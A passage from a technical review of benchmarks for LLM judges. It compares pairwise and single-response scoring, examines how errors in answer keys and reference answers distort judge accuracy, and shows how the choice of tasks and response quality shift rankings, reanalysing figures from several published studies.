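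Jeong and colleagues explain the results by analogy with a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two engineers might pick the more fluent speaker even though the other has better technical skills, because fluency is easy to compare, while judging technical skill means examining each candidate carefully. Similarly, a judge comparing two responses can easily see which is longer or more confident, but has to check each one against the prompt to see whether it did what the user wanted. When a judge scores one response, there is no second response to make its style stand out.

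Some of their evidence supports this. They had judges list the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing, and then read 100 explanations that had led to the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but had given it too little weight.

Their remedy, called PREPAIR, delays the comparison:

1. The judge analyses the first response without seeing the second.
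2. It analyses the second without seeing the first.
3. It receives both responses and both analyses, and picks the better response.

Jeong and colleagues also tested a control in which the judge wrote the same two analyses while seeing both responses. If the mechanism they propose is right, separate analysis should help more than the control. For the five judges with undisputed results, average accuracy on LLMBar was 62% for plain comparison, 63% for the control and 71% for PREPAIR. Most of the improvement therefore came from analyzing the responses separately rather than from writing more.

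The 24.48% improvement reported in the paper is an average of relative gains. With Llama included, the average gain is about 11 percentage points, and nearly all of it came from the weaker judges. GPT-4 gained 3 points, while GPT-4o gained less than half a point and had the same accuracy as under the control. Both were still slightly more accurate on LLMBar when they scored each response separately. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR was still much more accurate than scoring, but up to 3 points less accurate than plain comparison. It also needs extra calls to the judge, although someone ranking many responses can reuse each analysis.

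### Fewer changes of mind, or coarser scores?

Tripathi and colleagues found an even larger difference between the protocols. They took pairs of MT-Bench answers, recorded which one the judge preferred, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the other. The rewrite made it more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts and any errors as they were. They then checked whether the judge switched to the rewritten answer:

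| Judge | Switched, scores | Switched, comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9% | 32% |

The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect on average, and the large models were about as easy to sway as the small ones. When Tripathi and colleagues made the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive, those models rose sharply when the ranking was based on comparisons and much less when it was based on scores.

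The 35% of comparisons that changed did not necessarily become wrong. MT-Bench questions are open-ended, and Tripathi and colleagues didn't check the changed preferences against people's. The stronger model's rewrite might have made some weak answers clearer, which would justify the change in preference.

The rewriting may have affected judges' scoring more than the 9% reflects, because rounding can hide small changes in a judge's impression. Suppose a judge's impression of two answers, before rounding, is 6.3 and 5.8, and a more assertive tone raises the second to 6.4. The judge would switch to the second answer in a comparison, but the same shift wouldn't change whole-number scores, since both answers round to 6 before and after the rewrite.

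A second experiment suggests that this happens a lot. Tripathi and colleagues simplified 400 prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Each prompt has formatting rules that a program can check, such as a reply of exactly three paragraphs, and the judges were supposed to consider only these rules. When both responses followed all the rules, the judges' scores tied on 85% to 93% of pairs, while their direct comparisons gave ties on 2% to 7%. A tie was the right answer here, so scoring did much better, although a judge that gave every response a 7 would have tied on every pair. The paper also describes averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Those averages would seldom tie exactly, so the count presumably uses rounded scores.

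Ruling out coarse scores as the whole explanation requires pairs in which one response really is better. Tripathi and colleagues made such pairs by breaking one, two or all three of the formatting rules in one response and making that response more assertive. With Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B as judges, the more assertive tone made comparisons much less accurate when the response broke only one or two rules, but it hardly changed the accuracy of the scores. A judge that gave everything the same score would have failed this test, so the scores must have responded to the broken rules more than to the tone.

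Scoring seems to protect against distracting features, at least when the fault is large enough to change the score. The gap between 35% and 9% probably exaggerates that protection. Scores may also do worse on faults subtler than a broken formatting rule, which is clear once the judge checks for it. The judges in *PERSEVALBENCH* gave both responses the same score in more than a third of the pairs, even though one response in each pair had a planted error.

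### When a judge contradicts itself

If a judge scores one response higher and then prefers the other, it has made at least one mistake. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often scores and comparisons conflict, but their definition covers more than outright reversals:

| Scores | Comparison | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| A 4, B 3 | A is better | No |
| A 4, B 3 | B is better | Yes |
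| A 4, B 3 | Tie | Yes |
| A 4, B 4 | A is better | Yes |
| A 4, B 4 | Tie | No |

Only the second row is a true contradiction. In the fourth row, the judge may have preferred A by less than a whole point. Most of the tied pairs in *PERSEVALBENCH* would count as conflicts under this definition, although the judges usually compared them correctly. The third row can also result from position bias, because Wang and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed.

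They collected about 10,800 pairs of responses to MT-Bench questions and to a harder set called ArenaHard, with people checking the correct scores and preferences. They balanced the pairs so that every score level was equally common, which means that the rates might be different on responses from everyday use. The last column shows the rates after the remedy described below:

| Judge | Conflicts, whole-number scores from 1 to 5 | Conflicts, TrustJudge |
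|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

A version of the 8B model trained further in step-by-step reasoning had a conflict rate of 58.8%, twice that of the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. They may be right, but the evidence comes from a single small model.

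TrustJudge keeps information that is lost in a whole-number score. Suppose a judge gives one response a 90% chance of deserving a 4 and a 10% chance of deserving a 3, and gives another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. Both would usually get a 4, but their averages are 3.9 and 4.1. TrustJudge has the judge score on a 100-point scale, averages the scores weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. For comparisons, it adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across both orders of the responses and picks the outcome with the highest total.

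Using finer scores helps to show how much of the disagreement is due to rounding. Finer scores removed about a fifth of the conflicts for GPT-4o, and even for Llama 3.1 70B they removed only about a third. Tied scores should be rare at this precision, so in most of the remaining conflicts the comparison must have either favoured the lower-scored response or ended in a tie. The published rates don't separate these two cases, although only the first is a contradiction.

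Resolving conflicts made the judges' comparisons more accurate. GPT-4o's agreement with the human-checked preferences rose from 78.7% to 81.5%, and the smallest Llama's rose from 72.1% to 78.9%. The results for scores are less convincing. On the 5-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the correct one than the ordinary score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge, so it was about as likely to be worse as better.

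### Clear winners with nearly equal scores

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied what happens when a judge repeats the same evaluation. The study used 29 tasks, each with one response from GPT-4o mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair 50 times and scored each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

On most tasks, each judge kept choosing the same winner across trials. The median flip rate (the share of trials that didn't match the most common outcome) was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. A few unstable tasks raised the mean to about 14%. Yet the two responses' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan calls this a paradox and argues that forcing a choice creates differences that don't exist.

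The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the better one had little room to score higher. Yagubyan reports no significant difference in scores, but that test combined all the tasks. If one response were clearly better on half the tasks and the other on the rest, the combined difference could be close to zero.

A rough calculation also suggests that many of the small gaps were real. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The average of 50 scores therefore has a standard error of 0.6/√50, or 0.085, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.12. GPT-4.1 mini's typical gap of 0.36 is three times that last figure. One score per response would almost never reveal a gap that small, because each score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. So in many cases the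 comparisons may have reflected a small preference that was also present in the scores but took 50 repeats to see.

Yagubyan also worked out how many comparisons a stable verdict needs. The measure is how often the majority of a smaller number of trials picks the same winner as all 50:

| Tasks | Trials for 90% agreement | Trials for 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable tasks | 1 | 3 |
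| 15 unstable tasks | 15 | More than 50 |

The abstract says that unstable tasks need 15 trials for 95% agreement, but according to the results, 15 trials are enough only for 90%.

An average of 11 trials is a poor guide to how many a single task needs. If a judge prefers one response 90% of the time, a majority of three trials will favor that response 97% of the time. If the judge's preference is only 54% to 46%, it takes about 400 trials for the majority to match that preference with 95% certainty. Running all 400 seems unnecessary, since the first few dozen already show that the judge has almost no preference. A benchmark could run three to five trials on every pair and run more only where those trials disagree.

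Yagubyan randomised the order of the responses, so some of the flips may have been caused by the order rather than by chance. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, cut the mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Both judges are small OpenAI models, and OpenAI also made the models that wrote the responses, so the number of trials could be quite different for other judges.

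### When each protocol did better

The experiments disagree less once one separates them by the kind of pair and by what counts as success:

| Condition | Better protocol | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar style, one planted error, every pair needs a winner | Comparison | Liu and colleagues |
| The same pairs, but the user can discard ties | Scores | Liu and colleagues |
| Ordinary chat answers | Comparison, though coarse scores may explain part of its lead | Jeong and colleagues |
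| The worse response has superficial appeal | Scores | Jeong and colleagues, Tripathi and colleagues |
| Ranking models that differ widely, with both orders shown | Comparison, for repeatability | Anand |

The evidence that scores resist superficial appeal comes from judges released in 2024 or earlier. Jeong and colleagues found that scoring's advantage had almost disappeared by GPT-4o, so it may be small for current judges. But Tripathi and colleagues found no sign that their 70-billion-parameter judges were harder to distract than their 3-billion-parameter ones. The two studies used different models and different kinds of misleading responses, so neither result can be extended to today's judges with much confidence.

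Most collections of responses contain both subtle errors and misleading polish, so a team may not know in advance whether scoring or comparison suits its data. Running both on a sample would help, because the type of disagreement between them suggests its cause. If the judge gives two responses the same score but prefers the same one whichever is shown first, the difference is probably real but small. If one response scores clearly higher but the judge prefers the other in a comparison, someone should check whether the preferred response merely sounds better.

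## Where does the answer key come from, and what do its errors do?

A judge's benchmark score measures how often it agrees with the answer key. This equals its accuracy only if the key is right. Benchmark makers get their keys in five main ways, and each relies on an assumption that can fail:

| Source of the key | Assumption | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks the final answer or runs tests | A right result comes from sound work | Accepts lucky answers, or rejects right ones in an odd format |
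| People label, score or compare the responses | People can find the faults and agree on what matters | Misses difficult faults, or rewards style |
| A model writes a draft and people correct it | People notice the draft's mistakes | Keeps the most convincing mistakes |
| A strong model works alone | The model is right more often than the judges it helps to test | Contains mistakes that related judges repeat |
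| Someone plants a flaw in a response | The response was sound before, and the change makes it worse | Overlooks a flaw that was already there |

### What a wrong key does to the scores

Suppose 10% of the labels in a correct/incorrect key are wrong at random. A judge with a true accuracy of 95% agrees with the key when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so it appears to be 86% accurate. A judge with a true accuracy of 80% appears to be 74% accurate. For a key with error rate e and a judge with true accuracy a:

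apparent accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × a

Random errors shrink the gap between these judges from 15 points to 12, but they don't change which one is better. Anyone who knows e can also work backwards to a.

Errors that the judge shares with the key do more harm. A judge that made exactly the same mistakes as this key would be right 90% of the time but score 100%, 14 points more than the judge that is right 95% of the time.

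Most real judges fall between these extremes. Let j be the judge's error rate and b the share of items on which both the judge and the key are wrong. With only two possible labels, they agree whenever both are wrong, so

apparent accuracy = 1 − j − e + 2b

Each percentage point of shared errors therefore adds two points to the score. Here are three judges that are all right 90% of the time, marked with the same 90% accurate key:

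| Errors the judge shares with the key | b | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only as many as chance would produce | 1% | 82% |
| Half of the key's errors | 5% | 90% |
| All of the key's errors | 10% | 100% |

When a model drafts the answer key, the key tends to favour related models. Models from one family usually learn from similar data, and developers train some small models on a larger model's output. If the drafting model has learned an error, a related judge has probably learned it too and gets credit for agreeing with the key, while an unrelated judge that catches the error is marked wrong.

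Errors in the answer key are also rarely random. They probably occur most often on hard items, where judges make mistakes too, so even an unrelated judge may share more of them than chance would predict. Experts could recheck a random sample to detect the problem. With 200 items, they could estimate a 10% error rate to within about four percentage points. If the key's error rate were 10%, a judge that scored well above 90% would have to be repeating some of the key's mistakes.

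### Answers that a program can check

Labels from a program that compares final answers don't come from a model related to any of the judges. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used such programs in *JudgeBench* to build 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response. They argue that crowd workers can tell whether a response follows instructions or reads well, but often can't check advanced mathematics or code, and may choose whichever response is longer or sounds more plausible.

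The questions came from college exams with up to ten options per question, reasoning puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the makers kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. They reasoned that if a model can't answer a question consistently, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The same model wrote both responses, which keeps their style similar, so judges can't rely on style.

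In one pair, the question gives the total output power of a noisy communication channel and asks for the channel's capacity. The wrong response treats all of that power as signal and gets 0.79 bits. The right one subtracts the noise first and gets 0.5 bits. Both use the right formula and look equally competent.

The checking programs rejected some right answers because of their format, which would have let a judge find the "wrong" response without checking its content. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check each solution regardless of format, and they discarded any response on which it disagreed with the program. This second check doesn't catch right answers that rest on bad reasoning, and choosing questions that GPT-4o gets right only sometimes may make these more common. If a model reasons soundly on 20% of its attempts at a question and otherwise picks one of ten options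 at random, it will be right 28% of the time, and 8 of every 28 right answers will be lucky guesses.

The published scores stop at early 2025, so they say little about current models:

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% |

The two best judges in this table reason at length before answering. GPT-4o did much better than a judge making a new random guess each time, which would score only 25% under the form of both-order scoring that Tan and colleagues used. They compare the scores with a guessing rate of 50% instead, and describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random.

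The marking rule also complicates the comparison with reward models, which are trained to score each response separately. The order of the responses can't change a reward model's choice, and random scores would earn 50%. The best reward model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.3%, but the two results probably don't reflect equal skill.

An automatic key doesn't make the benchmark neutral, because the choice of model to write the responses matters too. When Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, the two leading general-purpose models changed places:

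| Judge | GPT-4o's responses | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost 20 points on its own responses, while the other judges lost between 1 and 7. Writing the responses puts a model at a disadvantage here, but drafting the answer key would give it an advantage. A benchmark that uses one model for both could favour or penalise it, depending on which effect is larger.

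### Labels from people

When no program can check an answer, experts can judge it instead, but they often disagree. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, which took about an hour each, then added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected 1,200 responses from six models. Three people, with the worked answer in front of them, labelled each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". A single mistake made the whole response incorrect.

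All three people gave the same definite label to only 54% of the responses, even though the questions were meant to have unambiguous answers. Krumdick and colleagues excluded from their experiments the 14% for which there was no majority or the majority was unsure. This makes the key more trustworthy but also removes many of the responses that are hardest to judge, so a judge probably scores higher on the rest than it would on everything a model writes.

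A majority vote removes only some errors. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, which leaves about the same 10% error rate as in the earlier example. If the three people overlook the same difficult faults, the majority will be wrong more often.

In open-ended tasks such as chat, some disagreement reflects taste, as it may have among the students in the SAGE study. If the answer key records only the winner, a 3–2 vote looks the same as a 5–0 vote. Publishing the votes would let others see whether a judge fails on clear cases or only on those where people disagree.

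### Drafts that people correct

Having a model draft the reference answers saves time and money, but the answers can be badly wrong. MT-Bench's standard procedure shows the judge reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 of these and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

People can correct GPT-4's drafts only if they notice the mistakes. In CriticEval, the people who corrected the drafts also discarded questions whose official answers were wrong, and Lan and colleagues inspected 5% of the finished work. We can't tell from this how many errors remain. If 20% of the drafts contained an error and people fixed half of those drafts, 10% of the finished references would still be wrong. The remaining errors would tend to be plausible ones, which models related to GPT-4 are also likely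 to make.

Even so, the references clearly helped models to grade critiques. Lan and colleagues had four models score critiques that people had already scored, with and without the corrected references. These are the correlations with people's scores, where 100 is perfect:

| Grader | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.18 | 47.26 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 38.97 | 22.35 |
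| Claude Instant | 36.88 | 19.88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.28 | 16.38 |

The average for people was 79.03, so the references closed more than half the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and people. They hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, perhaps because it couldn't compare two critiques well enough to use a reference. GPT-4 had drafted the references, but this doesn't obviously inflate its result, because people set the scores. A mistake that GPT-4 made both in the draft and as a grader should lower its correlation with those scores.

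Lan and colleagues also checked GPT-4's grades for comparisons and corrected answers, using 450 outputs from five models. The correlation between GPT-4's grades and people's was 70.27 for comparisons and 82.10 for corrections, compared with averages of 76.55 and 87.04 for people. GPT-4 always had the references, so we can't tell how much they contributed. All these figures pool nine tasks, and the quality of GPT-4's grading might differ greatly between, say, critiques of code and critiques of translations.

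### What happens when the judge gets a reference answer

A reference answer can also help with judging the response itself. Krumdick and colleagues tested five judges without a reference, with an answer the judge had written itself, and with the experts' answer. They separated the questions that each judge could answer from those it couldn't. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa:

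| Protocol | Could GPT-4o answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairwise | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Single-response | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single-response | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, which differs from row to row, so the safest comparisons are within a row. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, it agreed poorly with the experts unless it was given their answer, and the same was true of the other four judges. With the experts' answers, even Qwen 2.5 7B judged better than GPT-4o did without them.

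*JudgeBench* supports the same conclusion. Tan and colleagues had four judges answer the questions that the paired responses were written for, and each judge's accuracy was within seven percentage points of its score as a judge. GPT-4o, for example, answered 54.6% correctly and scored 56.6% as a judge. Random guessing would score differently on the two tasks, so the closeness is partly a coincidence, but the judges that answered more questions correctly also tended to judge better.

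A reference helps mainly because it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges several kinds of reference:

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by experts | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, and confirmed by people | 0.61 |
| An answer to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| The experts' answer, edited to make it wrong | 0.21 |

A slightly wrong reference did much more harm than an irrelevant one because judges used it to reject correct responses. In a few cases, a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that having people check a model's answers is enough, and the small advantage of expert-written answers is uncertain given the margins of error (0.06 and 0.07). But this test covered only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Harder questions may have no correct draft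 to approve, so someone would have to write the answer.

The benefit of the experts' answers may be slightly overstated, because the people who made the key had used the same answers. If an answer contained a mistake, the judge and the key could share it and therefore agree. But the experts had verified their answers, and a few such mistakes couldn't explain a rise from 0.30 to 0.83.

Giving the judge a reference answer also changes what the benchmark measures. In the razors example, a judge that knows the answer is 25 cents can reject 75 cents without noticing the free pack. This works for testing a grader that will always have references, but it gives little evidence of how well the judge would grade a new question without one.

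### A key from one model

*MM-Critic* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) went further and used a model to write nearly the whole key. The benchmark covers more than 500 tasks involving text and images, with 4,471 responses from 12 models. GPT-4o received each question, the response and an official or reference answer. It labelled the response correct or incorrect, scored it from 0 to 10 and wrote a reference critique. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the judges' critiques against these reference critiques, which had a fixed score of 8.

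GPT-4o had access to the answers when it made this key, so the key is better than GPT-4o's unaided judgments. Without the answers, GPT-4o matched its own key only 83% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini matched the key most often, at 90%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got the highest grades for its critiques. These results don't show whether the key favours OpenAI's models, because nobody knows the judges' true accuracy.

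Zeng and colleagues tested for such favouritism by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write new reference critiques for part of the benchmark. With GPT-4.1 still grading, the ranking of five judges by critique score stayed the same. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded instead, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places, but their scores had already been close. These results are reassuring about the ranking by critique score, at least among five judges of quite different ability.

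The test doesn't seem to cover the correct/incorrect labels. The reported accuracies are identical to three decimal places in all three versions, apart from one row that looks like a copying error. If Gemini had relabelled the responses, at least some of the accuracies should have changed. None of the three versions compares the key with people's judgments.

The pairs also have problems. Zeng and colleagues sorted responses into low, medium and high quality by GPT-4o's scores, then paired responses from different groups. GPT-4o's instructions defined a 4 as medium quality, but they put it in the low group, so a "low" response with a 4 could be paired with a "medium" one with a 5. Eight of the nine judges also did worse on pairs of low and high quality, which should be the easiest, than on pairs of low and medium quality. GPT-4o's accuracy was 74% on the low-high pairs and 85% on the low-medium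 pairs. Either GPT-4o's scores are a poor guide to how far apart two responses are in quality, or the results for the two kinds of pairs have been swapped.

One of the published examples casts doubt on the grading of critiques. A user had written a short Python program whose output had the wrong format, and a model wrongly blamed the first line. The reference critique says that the program fails to run because of line 4, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's critique says that it runs. The user quotes the program's output, which suggests that it ran. GPT-4.1 gave Claude's critique a 9 and wrote that both critiques broadly cover the necessary points, so it apparently missed the contradiction between them.

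Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single model may introduce systematic bias. They also found that GPT-4.1 tended to give longer critiques higher grades. Qwen2.5-VL 32B averaged 8.22 and the larger 72B version averaged 6.91, a difference they attribute to the 32B model's longer critiques.

### Planted flaws

RankJudge and PERSEVALBENCH plant flaws instead of searching for existing ones. The answer key is wrong if the planted change does no harm, or if the original already contained a flaw that nobody noticed.

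An unnoticed flaw in the original response does more harm in a single-response test than in a pairwise one. Suppose the original razor response overlooks the coupon, and the maker adds a second error by ignoring the free pack. In a pairwise test, the key is still right, because the original has one error and the altered version has two. In a single-response test, the key wrongly labels the original "correct", and a judge that spots the missing coupon loses a point. Planted flaws therefore make safer keys for pairs than for single responses. The results may still not carry over to ordinary responses, since planted errors could be easier or harder to find than the ones models make on their own.

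### Keys for single responses and keys for pairs

People often find it easier to choose between two responses than to score one. A teacher who can't decide whether an essay deserves a 6 or a 7 may have no trouble saying that it is better than another. But that preference doesn't record how much better the essay is, or whether either essay is good.

Preferences are least reliable when responses are close in quality. Suppose a benchmark maker derives preferences from scores, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The scores will reverse the true order about 24% of the time if one response is truly one point better, but only about 0.2% of the time if it is four points better. A key that doesn't record the size of the gap gives both preferences the same weight.

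Building pairs from correct/incorrect labels creates a different problem. Take a set in which half the responses are correct and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. If the maker pairs responses labelled "correct" with responses labelled "incorrect", then:

- 81% of the pairs really have a right and a wrong response, in the order the key says;
- 1% have them in the reverse order;
- 18% have two right responses or two wrong ones, so the key names a winner on correctness where there is none.

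A label for each response is more useful than a preference alone, because it can be used to test judges on both single responses and pairs. Krumdick and colleagues got 1,036 items for single-response judging and 604 pairs from their 1,200 labelled responses. *JudgeBench* also started with labels, but it paired each right response with a wrong one, so it had to discard every question that GPT-4o always got wrong. Those questions could have been used to test whether a judge would reject every response.

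## How do the choice of tasks and the quality of the responses change the scores?

Even with a perfect answer key, a judge's overall score depends on which tasks the benchmark includes, how good the responses are and which models wrote them. Changing any of these can change which judge ranks first.

### Results by task

Lan and colleagues published the average results of the judges they tested on each of CriticEval's nine tasks. The correlations here are with people's scores, and 100 is perfect:

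| What the judge does | Five language and chat tasks | Four mathematics and code tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a response (correlation) | 27.29 | 18.53 |
| Compares two responses (both-order score) | 27.00 | 11.36 |
| Scores someone else's critique (correlation) | 3.12 | 23.06 |

Judges had more trouble with mathematics and code than with other tasks, both when scoring single responses and when comparing pairs. In comparisons, their average of 11.36 on these tasks is about what a judge would get by choosing at random among "first", "second" and "neither". For single responses, results varied widely within the group. The correlation was 27.80 on mathematics solved with a program, higher than on general chat (20.60), but the two code tasks, at 13.38 and 10.37, lowered the group's average.

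The pattern reversed when judges scored critiques. Judges have a reference critique for this task. In mathematics, it can point to a definite wrong step, so judges can check whether the other critique found the same step. But two critiques of a chat answer can make different complaints and both be reasonable.

People's scores for chat critiques may also be less trustworthy. In one published example, a user asked how to detail a car (clean it thoroughly), and the response explained how to take it apart, including the fuel tank and doors. The critique called these instructions clear and suggested washing the car first. Three people scored the critique 4, 5 and 6 out of 7. A judge that gave it the low score it deserved would have lost marks for disagreeing with them.

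### How the mix of tasks can reverse a ranking

Suppose judge A is right on 80% of chat items and 50% of mathematics items, and judge B is right on 60% and 70%:

| Share of chat items | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71% | 63% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 30% | 59% | 67% |

A scores higher on the first benchmark and B on the last, although neither judge has changed. Someone who needs a judge for mathematics should choose B in either case, but overall scores of 71% for A and 63% for B would lead them to choose A.

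Overall correlations are even harder to interpret, because they aren't averages of the results for each task. In CriticEval, the average correlation for single responses was 35.75 with all tasks pooled, but no individual task had an average above 31.14. If both figures cover the same judges, pooling must have raised the correlation. It probably did so by giving judges credit for knowing which tasks tend to have worse responses, an effect similar to the one that inflated GPT-5's correlation across prompts.

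In *CRITICBENCH*, with worked examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B had a higher F1 than GPT-3.5 on commonsense questions (63.0 against 50.2) but a lower one on mathematics (55.1 against 62.0). A judge that labelled every response incorrect would score 61.1 on the commonsense questions and 79.9 on mathematics. Mistral's higher commonsense score may therefore come from flagging more responses rather than judging them better.

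The same difficulty affects what Lin and colleagues conclude about types of task. They compared how well models answer questions with how well they judge answers, and found that judging is the weaker skill in tasks that depend on details, such as counting objects or working out dates. In mathematics and code, they found it to be the stronger skill. These are the averages for 15 models:

| Domain | Accuracy when answering | F1 when judging | F1 for flagging half at random |
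|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 49.1 | 54.1 | 46.8 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 70.1 | 49.7 | 40.8 |
| Code | 38.0 | 49.2 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics | 35.1 | 48.3 | 57.1 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 65.3 | 26.8 | 40.5 |

Accuracy and F1 are different scales, so an F1 of 48 doesn't show that models judge mathematics better than they do it. The models did best on symbolic reasoning relative to random flagging, although Lin and colleagues say they struggle there. But random flagging is an imperfect baseline, and only the two error rates for each domain would show where the models judge best.

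The results for corrected answers don't have this problem, because they use accuracy throughout. Correcting the responses raised average accuracy in mathematics from 33.5% to 37.1%, but lowered it in commonsense from 56.0% to 43.5%. Only GPT-4's corrections helped with commonsense questions. A split between details and logic doesn't obviously explain why correction worked least well on commonsense.

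### Judging answers against supplied documents

Many systems now answer questions from documents that a search has retrieved, and a judge of such answers has to check them against those documents. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, introduced ContextualJudgeBench to test this. It has 2,000 pairs in eight parts of about 250 each, covering question answering and summaries. The judge must apply four criteria in a fixed order:

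1. If one response refuses to answer, decide whether the documents contain an answer. If they do, the refusal is worse. If they don't, it is better.
2. If both responses answer, prefer the one that the documents support (faithfulness).
3. If both are equally faithful, prefer the more complete one.
4. If both are equally complete, prefer the more concise one.

Some pairs come from responses people had already rated, and a model created the others by adding or changing a fault. For example, it made answers less concise by inserting quotations from the documents.

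The table gives both-order scores for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and three models trained specifically as judges. Guessing would score 25%:

| What separates the two responses | o1 | SFRJudge 70B | Skywork 70B | OffsetBias 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refusing to answer | 96.0% | 87.6% | 82.4% | 64.8% |
| Rightly refusing to answer | 48.4% | 32.4% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Faithfulness, answers | 84.4% | 60.8% | 48.0% | 34.0% |
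| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2% | 54.8% | 47.6% | 26.4% |
| Completeness, answers | 48.4% | 40.8% | 36.8% | 33.2% |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 21.1% |
| Conciseness, answers | 15.3% | 44.7% | 21.6% | 46.3% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0% | 36.1% | 27.9% | 23.0% |
| Average | 55.3% | 51.4% | 39.6% | 32.6% |

The first two rows need to be read together, because a judge that always preferred a response with an answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Skywork 70B came fairly close to these scores, so a benchmark with only answerable questions would have made it look like a very good judge of refusals.

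On average, o1 scores about 4 points higher than SFRJudge 70B, but a different choice of criteria would have changed that gap a lot. o1 leads by 67% to 55% when the two conciseness parts are excluded, while SFRJudge leads by 40% to 21% on those two parts alone. The small OffsetBias model has the lowest average of the four but the best score on concise answers, 31 points ahead of o1.

A preference for longer answers could explain why o1 scored 15.3% on conciseness, which is worse than guessing. The better answers in that part average 116 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the worse ones average 281. o1 may also have judged answers with added quotations to be more complete, in which case it was applying the third criterion, completeness. When Xu and colleagues gave judges only the criterion that mattered for each pair, scores rose most on conciseness and on unanswerable questions.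 Overall scores rose only slightly, so applying the criteria in order wasn't the judges' main difficulty.

Xu and colleagues also report that judges did worse on longer responses. The effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of the criteria, because the pairs that test conciseness have by far the longest responses and are also among those that judges most often get wrong. Comparing long and short responses within each criterion would help to separate the two.

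All of these judges date from early 2025 or before, and current models may do much better. The uneven results are therefore more useful as a reason to test each criterion separately than as a guide to which judge to use now.

### Better responses have less obvious faults

CriticEval's quality levels show what happens when the responses improve. Annotators sorted the errors into three kinds. Obvious errors are easy to find and correct. Complex errors, such as a faulty chain of reasoning, are hard to correct. Subtle errors are hard to find but usually easier to correct than complex ones.

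| | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 74.7% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Complex errors | 16.5% | 45.5% | 31.7% |
| Subtle errors | 8.9% | 25.0% | 47.9% |
| Average grade for written critiques, out of 10 | 5.14 | 4.76 | 4.66 |
| Correlation of scores with people's | 21.93 | 23.10 | 20.62 |
| Pass rate of corrected answers | 46.0% | 40.6% | 45.2% |

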